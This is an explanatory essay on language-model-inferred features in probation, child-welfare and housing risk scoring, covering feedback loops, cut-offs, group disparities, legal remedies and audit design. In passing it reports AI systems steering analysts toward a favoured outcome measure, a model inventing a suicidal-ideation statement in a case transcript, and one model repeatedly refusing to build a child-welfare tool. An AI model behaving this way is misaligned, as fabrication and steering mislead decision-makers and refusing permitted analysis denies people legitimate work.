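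Analysts may also be slow to overrule the model. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour. Zhang and Coston therefore advise analysts to specify the target and the training cases themselves.

Correct code still depends on the assumptions above, and the models seldom mentioned them. When the prompt told the newest models to train only on people without the intervention, 95 of 450 responses named an assumption that this requires. The study's child-welfare and healthcare records were synthetic, and nobody ran the code. Another language model graded the responses, though its judgements of whether the code was correct matched a researcher's on 104 of 105 sampled responses from newer models.

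### When an inferred need changes the outcome

Diversion programmes have the same problem, because the requirements that case managers set can affect whether someone completes the programme. For example, someone who received drug treatment may have completed it because of that treatment. FLAME's downstream model therefore predicts how people do under case managers' usual decisions, and can't show how they would do without a particular programme.

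The usual correction would be to train on people who did not receive that programme. But the fields that Li and colleagues describe don't include each participant's assigned programmes, so a developer could not identify these people. The inferred needs don't identify them either, because they record which programmes a language model would choose, not which ones the person attended.

If an agency assigned programmes based on inferred needs, those inferences would also affect the data used to retrain the model. Li and colleagues ran FLAME only on past records, so they could not observe this feedback loop. The two cases that follow are hypothetical and use invented numbers.

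Suppose FLAME correctly labels 200 clients as needing drug treatment. Without treatment, half of them would fail to complete the programme. With it, 20% fail, compared with 30% of other clients. When the agency retrains its model, the label "needs substance abuse treatment" becomes a sign of low risk. If treatment places go to the clients with the highest predicted risk, people with this label lose their priority, and their failure rate rises back towards 50%.

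Suppose FLAME wrongly gives the same label to 100 clients with no drug problem, 20% of whom would have failed anyway. The sessions clash with their jobs, and 35% fail. In the retrained model, the label predicts failure. A developer who keeps features that improve accuracy would see this as evidence for the label, although it was wrong about all 100 clients.

Conditions can affect the record even if they don't change behaviour. If a label leads to closer monitoring, staff may detect more of the offences committed by people with that label, and the label will again look more accurate than it is.

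### The people at highest risk may not benefit most

Even a correct estimate of how likely someone is to fail without help may be a poor guide to who should get a place. Suppose an agency has 100 places on a course and two groups of 100 clients. In one group, 60% would fail without the course and 55% with it. In the other, 40% would fail without it and 15% with it. Giving the places to the higher-risk group would prevent five failures, while giving them to the other group would prevent 25.

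To rank people by benefit, the agency would have to estimate

E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]

where Y(1) is the outcome with the course and Y is 1 for failure. As with testing whether someone needs treatment, this takes a comparison of people who did and did not get the service. Ranking by benefit also has a cost, because it can exclude people with the most severe problems if the available course does little for them.

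Whether to rank people by risk or by benefit depends on the service. Coston and colleagues focus on risk because child-welfare agencies have a duty to respond when a child may be in serious danger, even if other families are more likely to improve. An employment course carries no such duty, so the case for ranking by benefit is stronger.

### What happens at the cut-off

Agencies often have fewer places than people who qualify. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, set out what happens when an agency fills its places in strict order of priority. Everyone in the top categories gets a place until the agency reaches a category it can't fully serve. If people in that category have equal chances, each person's chance of a place is

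(B − A) / n

where B is the number of places, A is the number of people in higher categories, and n is the number in this one. Everyone in a lower category gets nothing.

In the earlier example of 1,000 clients, the language model labelled 280 as needing treatment, 70 of them wrongly, and missed 90 who did need it. Suppose labelled clients have priority.

| Treatment places | Chance with the label | Chance without it | People who need treatment and get it | Missed clients who get it |
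|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100% | 17% | 225 | 15 |
| 280 | 100% | 0% | 210 | 0 |
| 100 | 36% | 0% | 75 | 0 |

A client whose need the model missed still has a one-in-six chance of a place when there are 400 places, but no chance when there are 280 or fewer. The wrong labels also do more harm when places are short. With 100 places, removing the 70 wrong labels would raise every other labelled client's chance from 36% to 48%.

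An agency can also rank people individually by predicted risk. Suppose it has 100 places, and the clients ranked 100th and 101st have predicted risks of 41.2% and 41.0%. If a wrongly inferred need adds half a percentage point to the 101st client's risk, she takes the 100th client's place. Because the mistake is in her file, he could not find it by checking his own.

If the places are electronic tags instead of treatment slots, the same half point puts her under surveillance. With a fixed threshold, such as the COMPAS score of eight in Broward County, one person's score doesn't affect another's place, but a small change in a score near the threshold can still alter the decision.

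### Scarcity and differences between groups

*The Accuracy Trap*, a paper from August 2026, examines what a cut-off does to two groups with different average scores. It models each person's score as

Y = ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) ε

Here Z is the person's underlying risk, ε is random noise, and ρ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). Both groups have the same spread of risk, but their averages differ by Δ. D is the share of the higher-risk group above the cut-off t, divided by the same share for the other group. When the cut-off is high, D grows roughly in proportion to exp(t × ρ × Δ).

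Scarcer places therefore increase the ratio by raising t, and a less noisy score increases it by raising ρ. In a simulation with a gap of half a standard deviation and no noise, the higher-risk group was 1.6 times as likely to be selected when 45% of people got a place, and 2.8 times as likely when 5% did. For a score that is mostly noise, with a ρ of 0.2, the model's formula gives a ratio of only about 1.2 when 5% get a place. The ratio is lower because noise lifts some members of the lower-risk group over the cut-off, which happens less often when the ranking is more precise.

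The researchers then looked for this pattern in 37,201 case notes on the 583 Toronto families. Each family's risk score was the share of its notes in which Llama 3.1 found no progress towards the service goals. The average was 0.443 for the 178 families served by Inner Toronto teams and 0.385 for the 405 served by Outer Toronto teams. The table shows how many families in each area would receive extra support if the agency gave it to those with the highest scores.

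| Share of all families supported | Inner Toronto | Outer Toronto | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97.0% | 93.9% | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 45% | 49.7% | 42.9% | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| 25% | 32.6% | 21.5% | 1.5 | 11.1 |
| 15% | 20.1% | 12.6% | 1.6 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 9.1% | 3.2% | 2.8 | 5.9 |

The ratio keeps growing as support becomes scarcer, but the gap in percentage points shrinks once fewer than a quarter of families get it. *The Accuracy Trap* argues that the ratio is the better measure because a service can be effectively closed to one group while the absolute gap looks modest. Readers need both numbers to see that Outer Toronto families are about a third as likely as Inner Toronto families to get support, and that almost nobody in either area gets it.

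The ranking was hypothetical, and the result at 5% depends on very few families. The agency would support about 29 families, roughly 16 from Inner Toronto and 13 from Outer Toronto. If families in both areas had equal chances, the numbers would be about 9 and 20, so the ratio of 2.8 comes from a shift of around seven families.

The scores are also less accurate than the title might suggest. At the error rates that Moon and colleagues measured, a difference in case length alone could put two families more than nine points apart, compared with 5.8 points between the two areas. The researchers varied precision by adding random noise to the existing scores. This method shows what happens when an agency follows these scores more or less closely, but not what would happen if the scores measured need better.

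Whether the growing ratio is unfair depends on why the averages differ. If Inner Toronto families really need more support, the ranking works as the agency intends, and adding noise would give some places to families with less need. If the difference comes from labelling errors or out-of-date service plans, a small measurement problem causes a large difference in access when places are scarce.

*The Accuracy Trap* suggests that agencies could put people with similar scores into one broad band and draw lots within it. Moon and Guha also analyse a system that reserves a fixed share of places for each category, which keeps the ratio between categories constant as places run short, provided no category has more places than people. Either approach would give some places to people with lower scores. A lottery would be fairer to the two clients ranked 100th and 101st, whose scores are too close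 to justify treating them differently. But a band has to end somewhere, and a person just below it could still lose any chance of a place over half a percentage point.

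## Who answers for the decision and how it can be contested

Several people and organisations contribute to an inferred feature before it affects anyone. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues ask who should answer for a harmful decision that AI influenced: the practitioner who followed the output, the organisation that deployed the system or the developers who designed it. They warn that responsibility can spread so widely that people acknowledge the harm but nobody deals with it.

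### One disputed inference

In this invented case, a man on probation reports to his officer once a month. A case note reads "Came alone. Family out of the picture." He had actually said that his father was out of the picture, and his sister was waiting outside in the car. From the note, a language model infers that he "lacks social support". This raises the downstream model's estimate of his risk of a new arrest from 46% to 52%. The agency's cut-off for weekly reporting is 50%, so a new officer, who has never met the sister, moves him to weekly reporting.

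| Who | Contribution | Can explain | Can't explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the note | Wrote "family out of the picture" | What the man said | How a model would later use the sentence |
| Author of the template | Linked family contact to social support | Why the link seemed reasonable | Whether it holds for this man |
| Supplier of the language model | Trained the model | How the model did in general tests | Whether the man has support |
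| Agency | Added the feature and set the cut-off | The feature's weight and the reason for the cut-off | What happened at the appointment |
| Deciding officer | Ordered weekly reporting | Why she accepted the score | Why the model inferred a lack of support |

To contest the decision, the man needs to see the source facts, the inference, its weight and the decision itself. If he sees only the decision, he knows that he must report weekly but not why. If he sees only the note, he can correct the remark about his family, but he has no reason to think it mattered. If he also learns of the inference, he can mention his sister, but the officer can reply that support is only one factor among many. If he knows the weight, he can answer that without the inference he would be at 46% and still reporting monthly.

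He needs the figure for his own case. If the downstream model is a logistic regression, the same weight would move someone from 10% to about 12%, which would not change how often that person has to report. A general statement that social support has a "small effect" could therefore be accurate but mislead him about its effect in his case.

Different objections should also go to different people. The author of the note can correct what it says about the family of the person assessed. If that person has no family but has close friends, the note is accurate and the problem is in the template. He might instead agree that he lacks support but argue that the agency should therefore offer him a mentor rather than watch him more closely. Only the agency can answer that objection, because it decided how the feature would be used.

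If "lacks social support" remains in a stored column after the note is corrected, the agency has to run the inference and the prediction again, then reconsider the reporting level. It also needs to keep the original prompt, model version and output, because a newer model might give a different answer, leaving no way to investigate the first one. The agency should keep the model's rationale too, although it may not show what produced the inference.

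Keeping every version creates extra work. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues describe what happened when Hertfordshire Constabulary tried using language models to write witness statements. Officers saved time, but the disclosure officer and prosecutors had more to do because they had to disclose every version.

### The officer as a safeguard

Agencies often present the deciding officer as the safeguard against a bad score. The officer can ask follow-up questions, notice that a case note is ambiguous and reject the recommendation. This protects people only if officers reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones.

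Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested whether a risk tool improved bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin, using interim data from a randomised trial of 1,891 first-arrest cases. In a random half of cases, the judge received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, which scores nine factors covering criminal history and age. The judge then chose between cash bail and release on a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

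As with families whom screeners investigate, nobody can observe what someone given cash bail would have done without it. The researchers define the cost of a set of decisions as

R = p₁₀ + ℓ × p₀₁

Here p₁₀ is the share of all cases in which the judge chose a signature bond and the person was arrested for a new crime, p₀₁ is the share in which the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would not have been arrested on a signature bond, and ℓ is how bad the second mistake is compared with the first. p₀₁ can't be measured from the data, but the trial makes it possible to estimate how the recommendations changed it. Randomisation makes the two groups alike, so each should contain the same share of people who would not be arrested on a signature bond. If judges with the tool gave such people signature bonds in three percentage points more of all cases, they must have imposed unnecessary cash bail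 in three points fewer.

The recommendations did not significantly change how often the judge made either type of mistake. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in roughly three in ten cases, and showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. Further analysis suggested that the judge did not necessarily override the tool in the right cases. An agency therefore can't show that oversight works by counting how often its officers disagree with a score.

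The results don't support removing the human either. Following the tool alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail orders than the judge's decisions did. The data favoured the judge if an unnecessary cash bail order is counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a mistaken release. At lower ratios the comparison was inconclusive, and the tool alone was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried. They also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, an older language model, and prompted it to decide. Its decisions were also harsher than the judge's, with no significant difference in mistaken releases.

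These interim results cover about 40% of the trial's cases and concern bail. The tool was also much simpler than a model with inferred features. A judge can immediately understand nine factors about criminal history, but an officer who reads "lacks social support" may not know that it came from one ambiguous sentence.

The evidence that written explanations help is mixed at best. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with AI advice. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, tested 124 Dutch police officers, who tended to follow recommendations that matched their own professional judgement. Explanations had no detectable effect on their trust. Neither experiment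 used rationales from current language models or involved probation files.

Officers also have reasons to accept a high score. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues point out that a practitioner who departs from a recommendation in a high-risk case could face criticism. If the officer keeps the man on monthly reporting and he commits a serious offence, investigators will find the score she rejected. But the burden of unnecessary weekly reporting would fall almost entirely on him.

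She may also have little time to check. The Probation Institute's *Probation Quarterly* (2026) reports that members of the probation union Napo voted to strike over pay and workloads in England and Wales, and that inspectors had found continuing workforce instability. High turnover makes it more likely that the officer reading a note did not write it and can't remember the sister.

### The case for written inferences

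A language model may infer that a man has no support because one relative is absent. Officers make such assumptions too, often without writing them down, and a stored inference at least gives the man something to challenge. If his complaint exposes the mistake, the agency can also search its records for other people affected by it. It would be much harder to find every case in which an officer had made the same assumption without recording it.

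Inconsistency between officers is also a problem, and the same inspectors raised concerns about the consistency of risk assessment. In the same issue of *Probation Quarterly*, Natasha Du Rose describes how progress through prison, parole and probation can depend on individual decisions and opportunities, and calls for more consistency and transparency. Stephanie Fleming and Janna Broaddus examine automated systems and argue that records should include the reasoning behind a decision as well as its outcome.

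That last proposal doesn't require inferred features. An agency could ask officers to write two sentences explaining why they changed a reporting level. This would take time, and officers' stated reasons can be unreliable too. But it is fairer to compare a language model with this practice than with unrecorded decisions, since an agency can keep records without a model. An inference that the agency stores but never shows the man may also pass from one officer to the next.

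### The EU AI Act

A ban in the European Union's AI Act may affect risk scores in probation. The Act prohibits AI systems that assess or predict the risk of someone committing a crime "based solely on the profiling" of that person or on an assessment of their personality traits, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their behaviour or economic situation.

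The Act is narrower than Nguyen and colleagues suggest. They describe it as banning reoffending tools and conclude that it probably excludes all demographic inputs, but the word "solely" in the ban leaves room for other evidence. The Act's list of high-risk systems also includes tools that assess the risk of reoffending "not solely" through profiling, so the legislators expected some such tools to remain lawful.

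It is unclear whether the ban would cover a system that uses inferred features, and no court ruling has settled the question. The ban seems more likely to cover a prediction that rests mainly on inferred isolation and low status than one that rests on recent convictions. An agency could argue that the assessment does not rest solely on profiling because its officer considers the whole case, but this argument is weaker if officers nearly always accept the score.

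The Act also bans some social scoring, and the ban expressly covers scores based on "inferred or predicted" personal characteristics. It applies if a score built over time leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour. A housing service's inference about a tenant could raise this issue if a probation department later used it to increase supervision, though it is debatable whether the two contexts are unrelated.

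Systems on the high-risk list are legal but subject to requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The list covers tools that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential assistance and services, which can include housing assistance. It also covers tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. The term "law enforcement authorities" includes bodies that carry out criminal penalties, so it appears to include probation services. A tool that ranks child-welfare reports for investigation does not clearly fit either description.

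The Act can exempt a system from the high-risk rules if it only performs a preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. A supplier whose system infers features such as "lacks social support" probably cannot rely on this exemption, even if another model makes the final prediction, because inferring such a feature is an automated evaluation of a person.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the high-risk duties. These are the dates that matter here:

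| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans on crime prediction based solely on profiling and on social scoring |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation, including wider permission to use sensitive data to check for bias |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other parts of the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk systems described above, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities were already using |

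The delay happened because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

An agency that starts using a system in November 2027 could avoid the high-risk duties until August 2030, provided the system's design doesn't change significantly. The grace period also covers further copies of the same type and model, so a supplier could keep selling an existing product to other agencies. Replacing the system's language model might count as a significant change, which could matter often because suppliers replace these models quickly.

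The permission to use sensitive data is more immediately useful. An agency may now process data such as ethnic origin when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The European Union singles out systems whose outputs influence later inputs, which includes a system whose inferred needs affect the records used to retrain it. The provision doesn't require the agency to look for bias.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. It took effect in August 2026 despite the postponement. But it covers only systems on the high-risk list, and the rules for classifying those systems don't apply until December 2027. It is untested whether the man could use this right before then. Even afterwards, an explanation of "the role of the AI system" might describe the final risk score without mentioning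 the inference about his family.

### Credit scores and intermediate scores

EU data-protection law may apply to companies that calculate scores as well as to the organisations that use them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies that only calculate scores used to argue that this did not cover them because someone else made the decision later.

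In the *SCHUFA* case, the EU Court of Justice rejected the argument that a company that only supplies a score makes no decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score on a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. The court held on 7 December 2023 that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might not get an explanation from either company, because the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA could say it had made no decision.

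If a housing officer almost always follows a downstream model's ranking, the same reasoning suggests that the ranking is the decision. It is less clear whether that reasoning also applies to an inferred feature the model uses. It might, because a separate company could supply the feature, and the agency would then know no more about its origin than the lender knew about SCHUFA's score. But a feature is usually one of many inputs, and a model may rely on it heavily in one case and hardly at all in another. I know of no ruling by the court on this kind of intermediate feature.

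The agency may have to explain the feature even if inferring it is not a separate decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how different data would have changed the result could be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the supplier claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

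For a housing applicant, such an explanation might be that the inference "lacks social support" moved her from 101st place to 90th. The words "actually applied" also mean that a plausible rationale would not meet this standard if it left out what produced the inference.

This reasoning is harder to apply to probation. The GDPR doesn't cover authorities when they process data to carry out criminal penalties. Directive 2016/680 also restricts solely automated decisions in that setting, but its right of access does not expressly include information about the logic involved. It does require authorities to distinguish, as far as possible, between data based on facts and data based on personal assessments. That requirement suits inferred features quite well, since a file should not record "lacks social support" as if someone had observed it. But a language model's inference is not obviously a *personal*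 assessment either, so it is uncertain how the requirement applies.

### American courts and state laws

The best-known American ruling on risk scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis argued that a judge had violated his right to due process by considering a COMPAS score whose calculation was a trade secret. The court ruled that judges may consider such scores, but not as the deciding factor, and not to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They may use scores to help set conditions of probation and supervision. The court also required reports containing scores to warn judges that the method is secret and relies on group data, and that there are concerns about how it treats minorities.

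The court reasoned in part that Loomis could verify the information COMPAS used, because it came from his own answers and his public criminal record. That reasoning applies less well to an inferred feature. The man in the example never answered a question about social support, and no public record contains the answer. A court could distinguish *Loomis* on this ground or decide that access to the case note is enough.

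The court also approved the use of gender because it improved accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues contrast this with a New Jersey law that bars pretrial release recommendations from discriminating by gender or socioeconomic status.

Challengers got more access to the method in a later case, *Flores v. Stanford* (2021). A federal court in New York let an expert inspect the data used to train COMPAS, under strict confidentiality, for people who said the tool penalised them for having been young when they offended. The order dealt with disclosing evidence and didn't decide whether the use of age was unlawful, though Nguyen and colleagues read it as an implicit position against using age. Getting this access also took a lawsuit and an expert, which isn't realistic for someone disputing a change from monthly to weekly reporting.

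Some state laws require more disclosure from the start. California requires agencies to publish how a pretrial tool scores and weights each item, and how accurate the tool is by race, gender and type of offence. If "lacks social support" were an item in such a tool, the law would appear to require agencies to publish its weight, but perhaps not the prompt or reasoning that produced the item.

Illinois, where Li and colleagues obtained their data, bars its statewide pretrial tool from discriminating by education, socioeconomic status or neighbourhood. FLAME's template adds points for all three, so it would be hard to defend under that rule. However, the rule is about pretrial release and does not directly cover a diversion programme. It is also unclear whether an inferred need that depends partly on schooling or address would count as discrimination.

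### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canadian law offers a more direct way to challenge the validity of an inference. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man in federal prison, objected to five psychological and risk tools because nobody had shown that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court held that the correctional service had broken its statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure that information about prisoners is accurate. The service had known about the concern for years but had not done research to resolve it. The court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims.

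Ewert did not have to prove that the tools were biased. The majority also treated their results as "information" about him, so the duty covered what the tools produced as well as what staff entered. An inferred feature fits this reasoning better than it fits any of the American cases. If a federal prison used one for Indigenous people without checking its accuracy for them, they would have a strong argument under *Ewert*. The duty comes from a particular statute, though, so it doesn't automatically cover a provincial probation office or a housing service.

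In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions, with effect from early 2026. When a significant decision is made without "meaningful human involvement", the person must be able to learn about it, comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Separate but similar rules cover the execution of criminal penalties. These safeguards don't apply if an officer in England makes a real judgement about the man's reporting level, but they might if she only clicks to approve the score. The law therefore relies heavily on human involvement, and Ben-Michael and colleagues' trial casts doubt on the value of that involvement.

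He could also ask for a correction, but the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate data as incorrect or misleading "as to any matter of fact". The remark about his family is a matter of fact, but the agency might reply that "lacks social support" is an opinion. He would then have to argue that the phrase is at least misleading because it rests on a false statement. How this definition applies to a feature inferred by a language model is untested.

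When someone contests a decision, the agency can't simply refer them to its supplier. In *Bridges*, a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because it had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court held the police responsible even though the manufacturer had kept its training data confidential. The same duty applies to public bodies that run probation and housing services, so an agency that buys inferred features would have to check for bias itself or find a supplier willing to answer its questions.

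## Safeguards and audits, and what each can detect

An agency that wants to use an inferred feature can check it before anyone runs the model, while the model reads a file, and after an officer receives the result. No single check can detect every way the feature can go wrong. The table uses "lacks social support" as an example.

| Fault | Checks that could find it | Checks that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
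| The case note misreports what the man said | Asking him; a correction request | Links to the source text; repeated runs |
| The note is right but the inference is false | Expert review that includes an interview | Repeated runs, if the model always makes the same mistake |
| The file contains too little to judge | An "unknown" option | A test of overall accuracy |
| The feature is wrong more often for women | An error audit by group | A test of overall accuracy |
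| The stated reason didn't produce the answer | Changing the cited fact and rerunning the model | Links to the source text; ratings of plausibility |
| The feature is correct but shouldn't affect supervision | A list of permitted inferences | Every test of accuracy |

### Before anyone runs the model

The cheapest safeguard is to write down what the feature is for and what the model should predict. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026), a voluntary guide from an American think tank, makes this its first step. An agency describes its problem in measurable terms, explains why an AI tool would solve it better than the alternatives, and decides in advance how large an improvement would justify the cost. An agency that can't do this should pause. To write such a statement for FLAME, Li and colleagues would have had to decide whether the support columns represent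 what a client needs or what the programme requires.

Zhang and Coston offer more technical guidelines for analysts who have a language model write their prediction code. The analyst first states the target in words, such as a child's risk of harm if the agency closes the report. The analyst then writes down the quantity in the data that stands in for the target, here E[Y | X, T = 0], and the assumptions that connect the two, including that a repeat report is a reasonable proxy for harm. The prompt should also name the outcome, the past decision and the predictors, state which predictors the agency knew before the decision, and specify which records to train on. Once the model has written the code, the analyst checks the code itself to see which columns and records it uses, rather than relying on the model's explanation.

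The guidelines also call for a separate plan for ethical problems, because language models point them out only occasionally. In the experiment, models refused to build the child-welfare tool 44 times, and 43 of those refusals came from one model.

The experiment supports the advice about prompts, since 99–100% of the programs estimated the right quantity when the prompt gave the target, the assumption and the procedure together. But Zhang and Coston have not tested the guidelines in real workflows, so nobody knows whether busy analysts would follow the checklist or find mistakes with it. The guidelines also apply to the prediction model as a whole, and even a perfect statement of its target would not reveal facts about an individual, such as that he has a supportive sister.

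An agency could also list which features a model may infer and how staff may use each one. It might allow "has trouble travelling to appointments" for arranging bus passes and rule out all inferences about mental health. The list could adopt a rule proposed in *Response to the National Institute of Justice's Request for Input* (Bliss, Butler and colleagues, 2024), which would let information about someone's home, work, family and education guide offers of support, but never justify detention or closer supervision. Under this rule, FLAME's inferred needs could help a case manager choose a course but could not enter a model that sets supervision levels.

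A list of permitted features is easy to write but hard to enforce, because poverty can influence one even if the model never mentions poverty. Nobody appears to have tested such a list in probation.

Before adopting an inferred feature, an agency should also train a model without it and compare the two on held-out cases, as Li and colleagues did. A stricter comparison would give the simpler model easily obtained versions of the same information, such as census figures and a few written rules. Bliss and colleagues give reason to expect small differences, since the Public Safety Assessment, a simple published formula, and COMPAS, which is proprietary, both have AUCs between 0.65 and 0.70 on various datasets. FLAME predicts a different outcome, but its eight-point gain for gradient-boosted trees is large enough to justify checking it with only the fields known at entry.

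An agency with enough past cases can make the comparison quickly. It should not rely on accuracy alone because, as the Partnership on AI's *Minimum Requirements for the Responsible Deployment of Criminal Justice Risk Assessment Tools* points out, even a useless model of a rare event can have high accuracy. The comparison will identify a feature that adds nothing to the predictions, but a feature that improves them by acting as a proxy for a person's county could still pass.

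### While the model reads the file

An agency can require the model to attach a source passage to every factual claim. If the model writes that a client's family has broken off contact, it must copy the relevant sentence from the case note, and a simple program can confirm that the sentence is in the note. If claims had been linked to a transcript, this check could have caught the invented statement about suicidal ideation that a British social worker deleted. In FLAME's example, links to the recorded fields would show that "lacks social support" is based on the client's marital status, drug use and address.

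No passage states an inferred feature directly, so links to the source text can lead only to its premises, and a person still has to judge whether the conclusion follows. Producing the links takes little computation, but reading the passages takes time. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues warn that carefully checking a tool's output can increase the administrative work the agency hoped to reduce.

The model also needs the options "unknown" and "none" so that it doesn't have to guess. FLAME has to choose three programmes for everybody, and Moon and colleagues' prompt allowed only yes or no. These options are easy to add, and an agency can test whether the model uses them properly. For example, the agency could remove every fact that bears on social support from 100 records and count how often the model answers anything other than "unknown", since each such answer would be a guess. This test doesn't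 require outcome data or interviews.

Most records from Will County have no usable marital status, so "unknown" might appear mainly there, and a downstream classifier could learn to treat it as a sign that someone lives in Will County. The agency should therefore ask the client when a value is "unknown" and keep "unknown" out of the risk score.

Repeated runs show whether an answer is stable. If six of ten runs on the same file produce "lacks social support", storing that answer as a fact would hide the uncertainty, so the agency should send the file to a person. Repeated runs won't reveal a consistent error, such as always treating single people as isolated, because the model will give the same wrong answer each time. Ten runs use ten times as much computing as one, but this still costs little compared with an officer's time. Researchers routinely use repeated runs to measure chance variation,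 though nobody appears to have tested them as a safeguard in probation offices.

Li and colleagues suggested adding confidence scores to FLAME. They cite multicalibration, a method that adjusts the scores to match the model's actual success rate within many overlapping groups, such as women, men and people in Peoria County. An agency can make this adjustment only if it knows the correct answers for a sample of cases, and the Illinois data contain no correct answers about clients' needs. The model's unadjusted confidence is a poor substitute, since models that interpret images reported high confidence in about two thirds of their wrongful refusals of bail.

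Bliss and colleagues recommend another kind of uncertainty estimate, in which the system reports less certainty when few people in the training data had records like the defendant's. An agency can calculate this estimate without knowing any correct answers, because it depends only on how unusual the record is. The estimate would not detect a mistake that the system often makes about a common type of client.

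### After the inference

The human annotators Li and colleagues were hiring in 2024 could find misread fields and illogical steps, but the agency can check whether an inferred need is real only by interviewing clients. It should choose these clients at random and include some whom the model did not label as having the need.

If an audit of 50 random interviews finds no wrong labels, the true error rate could still be almost 6%. If five of the 50 labels are wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Reducing that margin to four points would take about 216 interviews.

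Some errors matter much more than others. Recidiviz's *How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* describes how the organisation grades errors in the output of its AI tools by their consequences. An error is "BAD" if it could lead to the wrong administrative response, such as a case note that a client uses drugs when the client said the opposite. It is "PARTIAL" if it causes inconvenience or reduces trust, such as assigning a task to the wrong person. Recidiviz reports that BAD errors are rare and that it investigates the cause of each one. An agency could grade inferred features the same way. A wrongly inferred need for a job course might be PARTIAL if the client can decline the course, and BAD if the course becomes a compulsory condition.

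A feature that passes these checks can fail later because a supplier updates the language model or officers change how they write notes. Under the Council on Criminal Justice framework, an agency reassesses its riskier tools every year and immediately after any major update. It could also keep 100 fixed test files and rerun them whenever the model changes. This would show within a day whether the answers had changed, but not whether they had improved. Recorded outcomes take longer, and the agency's own services affect them. In an example from Bliss and colleagues, a new diversion programme lowers some people's risk, so an older tool overestimates it.

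Audits of simpler tools have produced useful corrections. Researchers who examined New Mexico's prison classification system found that infractions more than two years old had little or no relevance to a prisoner's future behaviour, and recommended that the corrections department stop counting them. An assumption inside a written rationale, such as the link between being single and being isolated, is much harder to separate out and test than the age of an infraction.

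The person affected may be the only one who knows that a case note is false. A correction route can therefore find errors that source links and repeated runs miss, but only if the person learns about the inference and is willing to complain. An agency can't estimate the error rate from complaints, because the people who complain are not a random sample. If it received three complaints about 1,000 inferences, the number of wrong inferences could still be three or 300.

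### How many cases a group audit needs

Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 70% of the men who will fail a programme but only 60% of the women who will. To detect this gap, an auditor has to decide how much risk of error to accept. A common choice is a 5% chance of reporting a gap when none exists and an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The second figure is called the power of the test. The number of cases required in each group is approximately

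n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true positive rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. With rates of 0.70 and 0.60,

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 353

The auditor needs about 350 men and 350 women who failed the programme, because people who completed it don't affect the true positive rate. If 30% of people fail, the auditor has to follow nearly 1,200 people of each sex. Detecting a five-point gap, 70% against 65%, would take about 1,370 failures in each group.

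FLAME's data are probably too small for this. If they cover the same 2,497 people as Li and colleagues' staffing study, the 20% held back for testing would include roughly 100 to 125 women. At a failure rate of 30%, only 30 to 38 of them would have failed, about a tenth of the number required. The audit of housing predictions included even fewer women.

Auditing the inferred need would be even harder, because assessors would have to establish which clients actually need treatment. If 30% do, finding 350 in each group would take about 2,350 interviews. If each took 45 minutes to an hour, as an LSI-R interview does, one assessor would need at least a full working year to complete them.

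A small agency might have only 50 people with the outcome in each group. It would have about an 18% chance of detecting the ten-point gap, and could reliably detect only gaps of around 26 points or more. If the classifier identified 35 of the 50 men and 30 of the 50 women, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −9 to +29 points. The agency should publish that interval, because reporting "no significant difference" would be technically correct but badly misleading.

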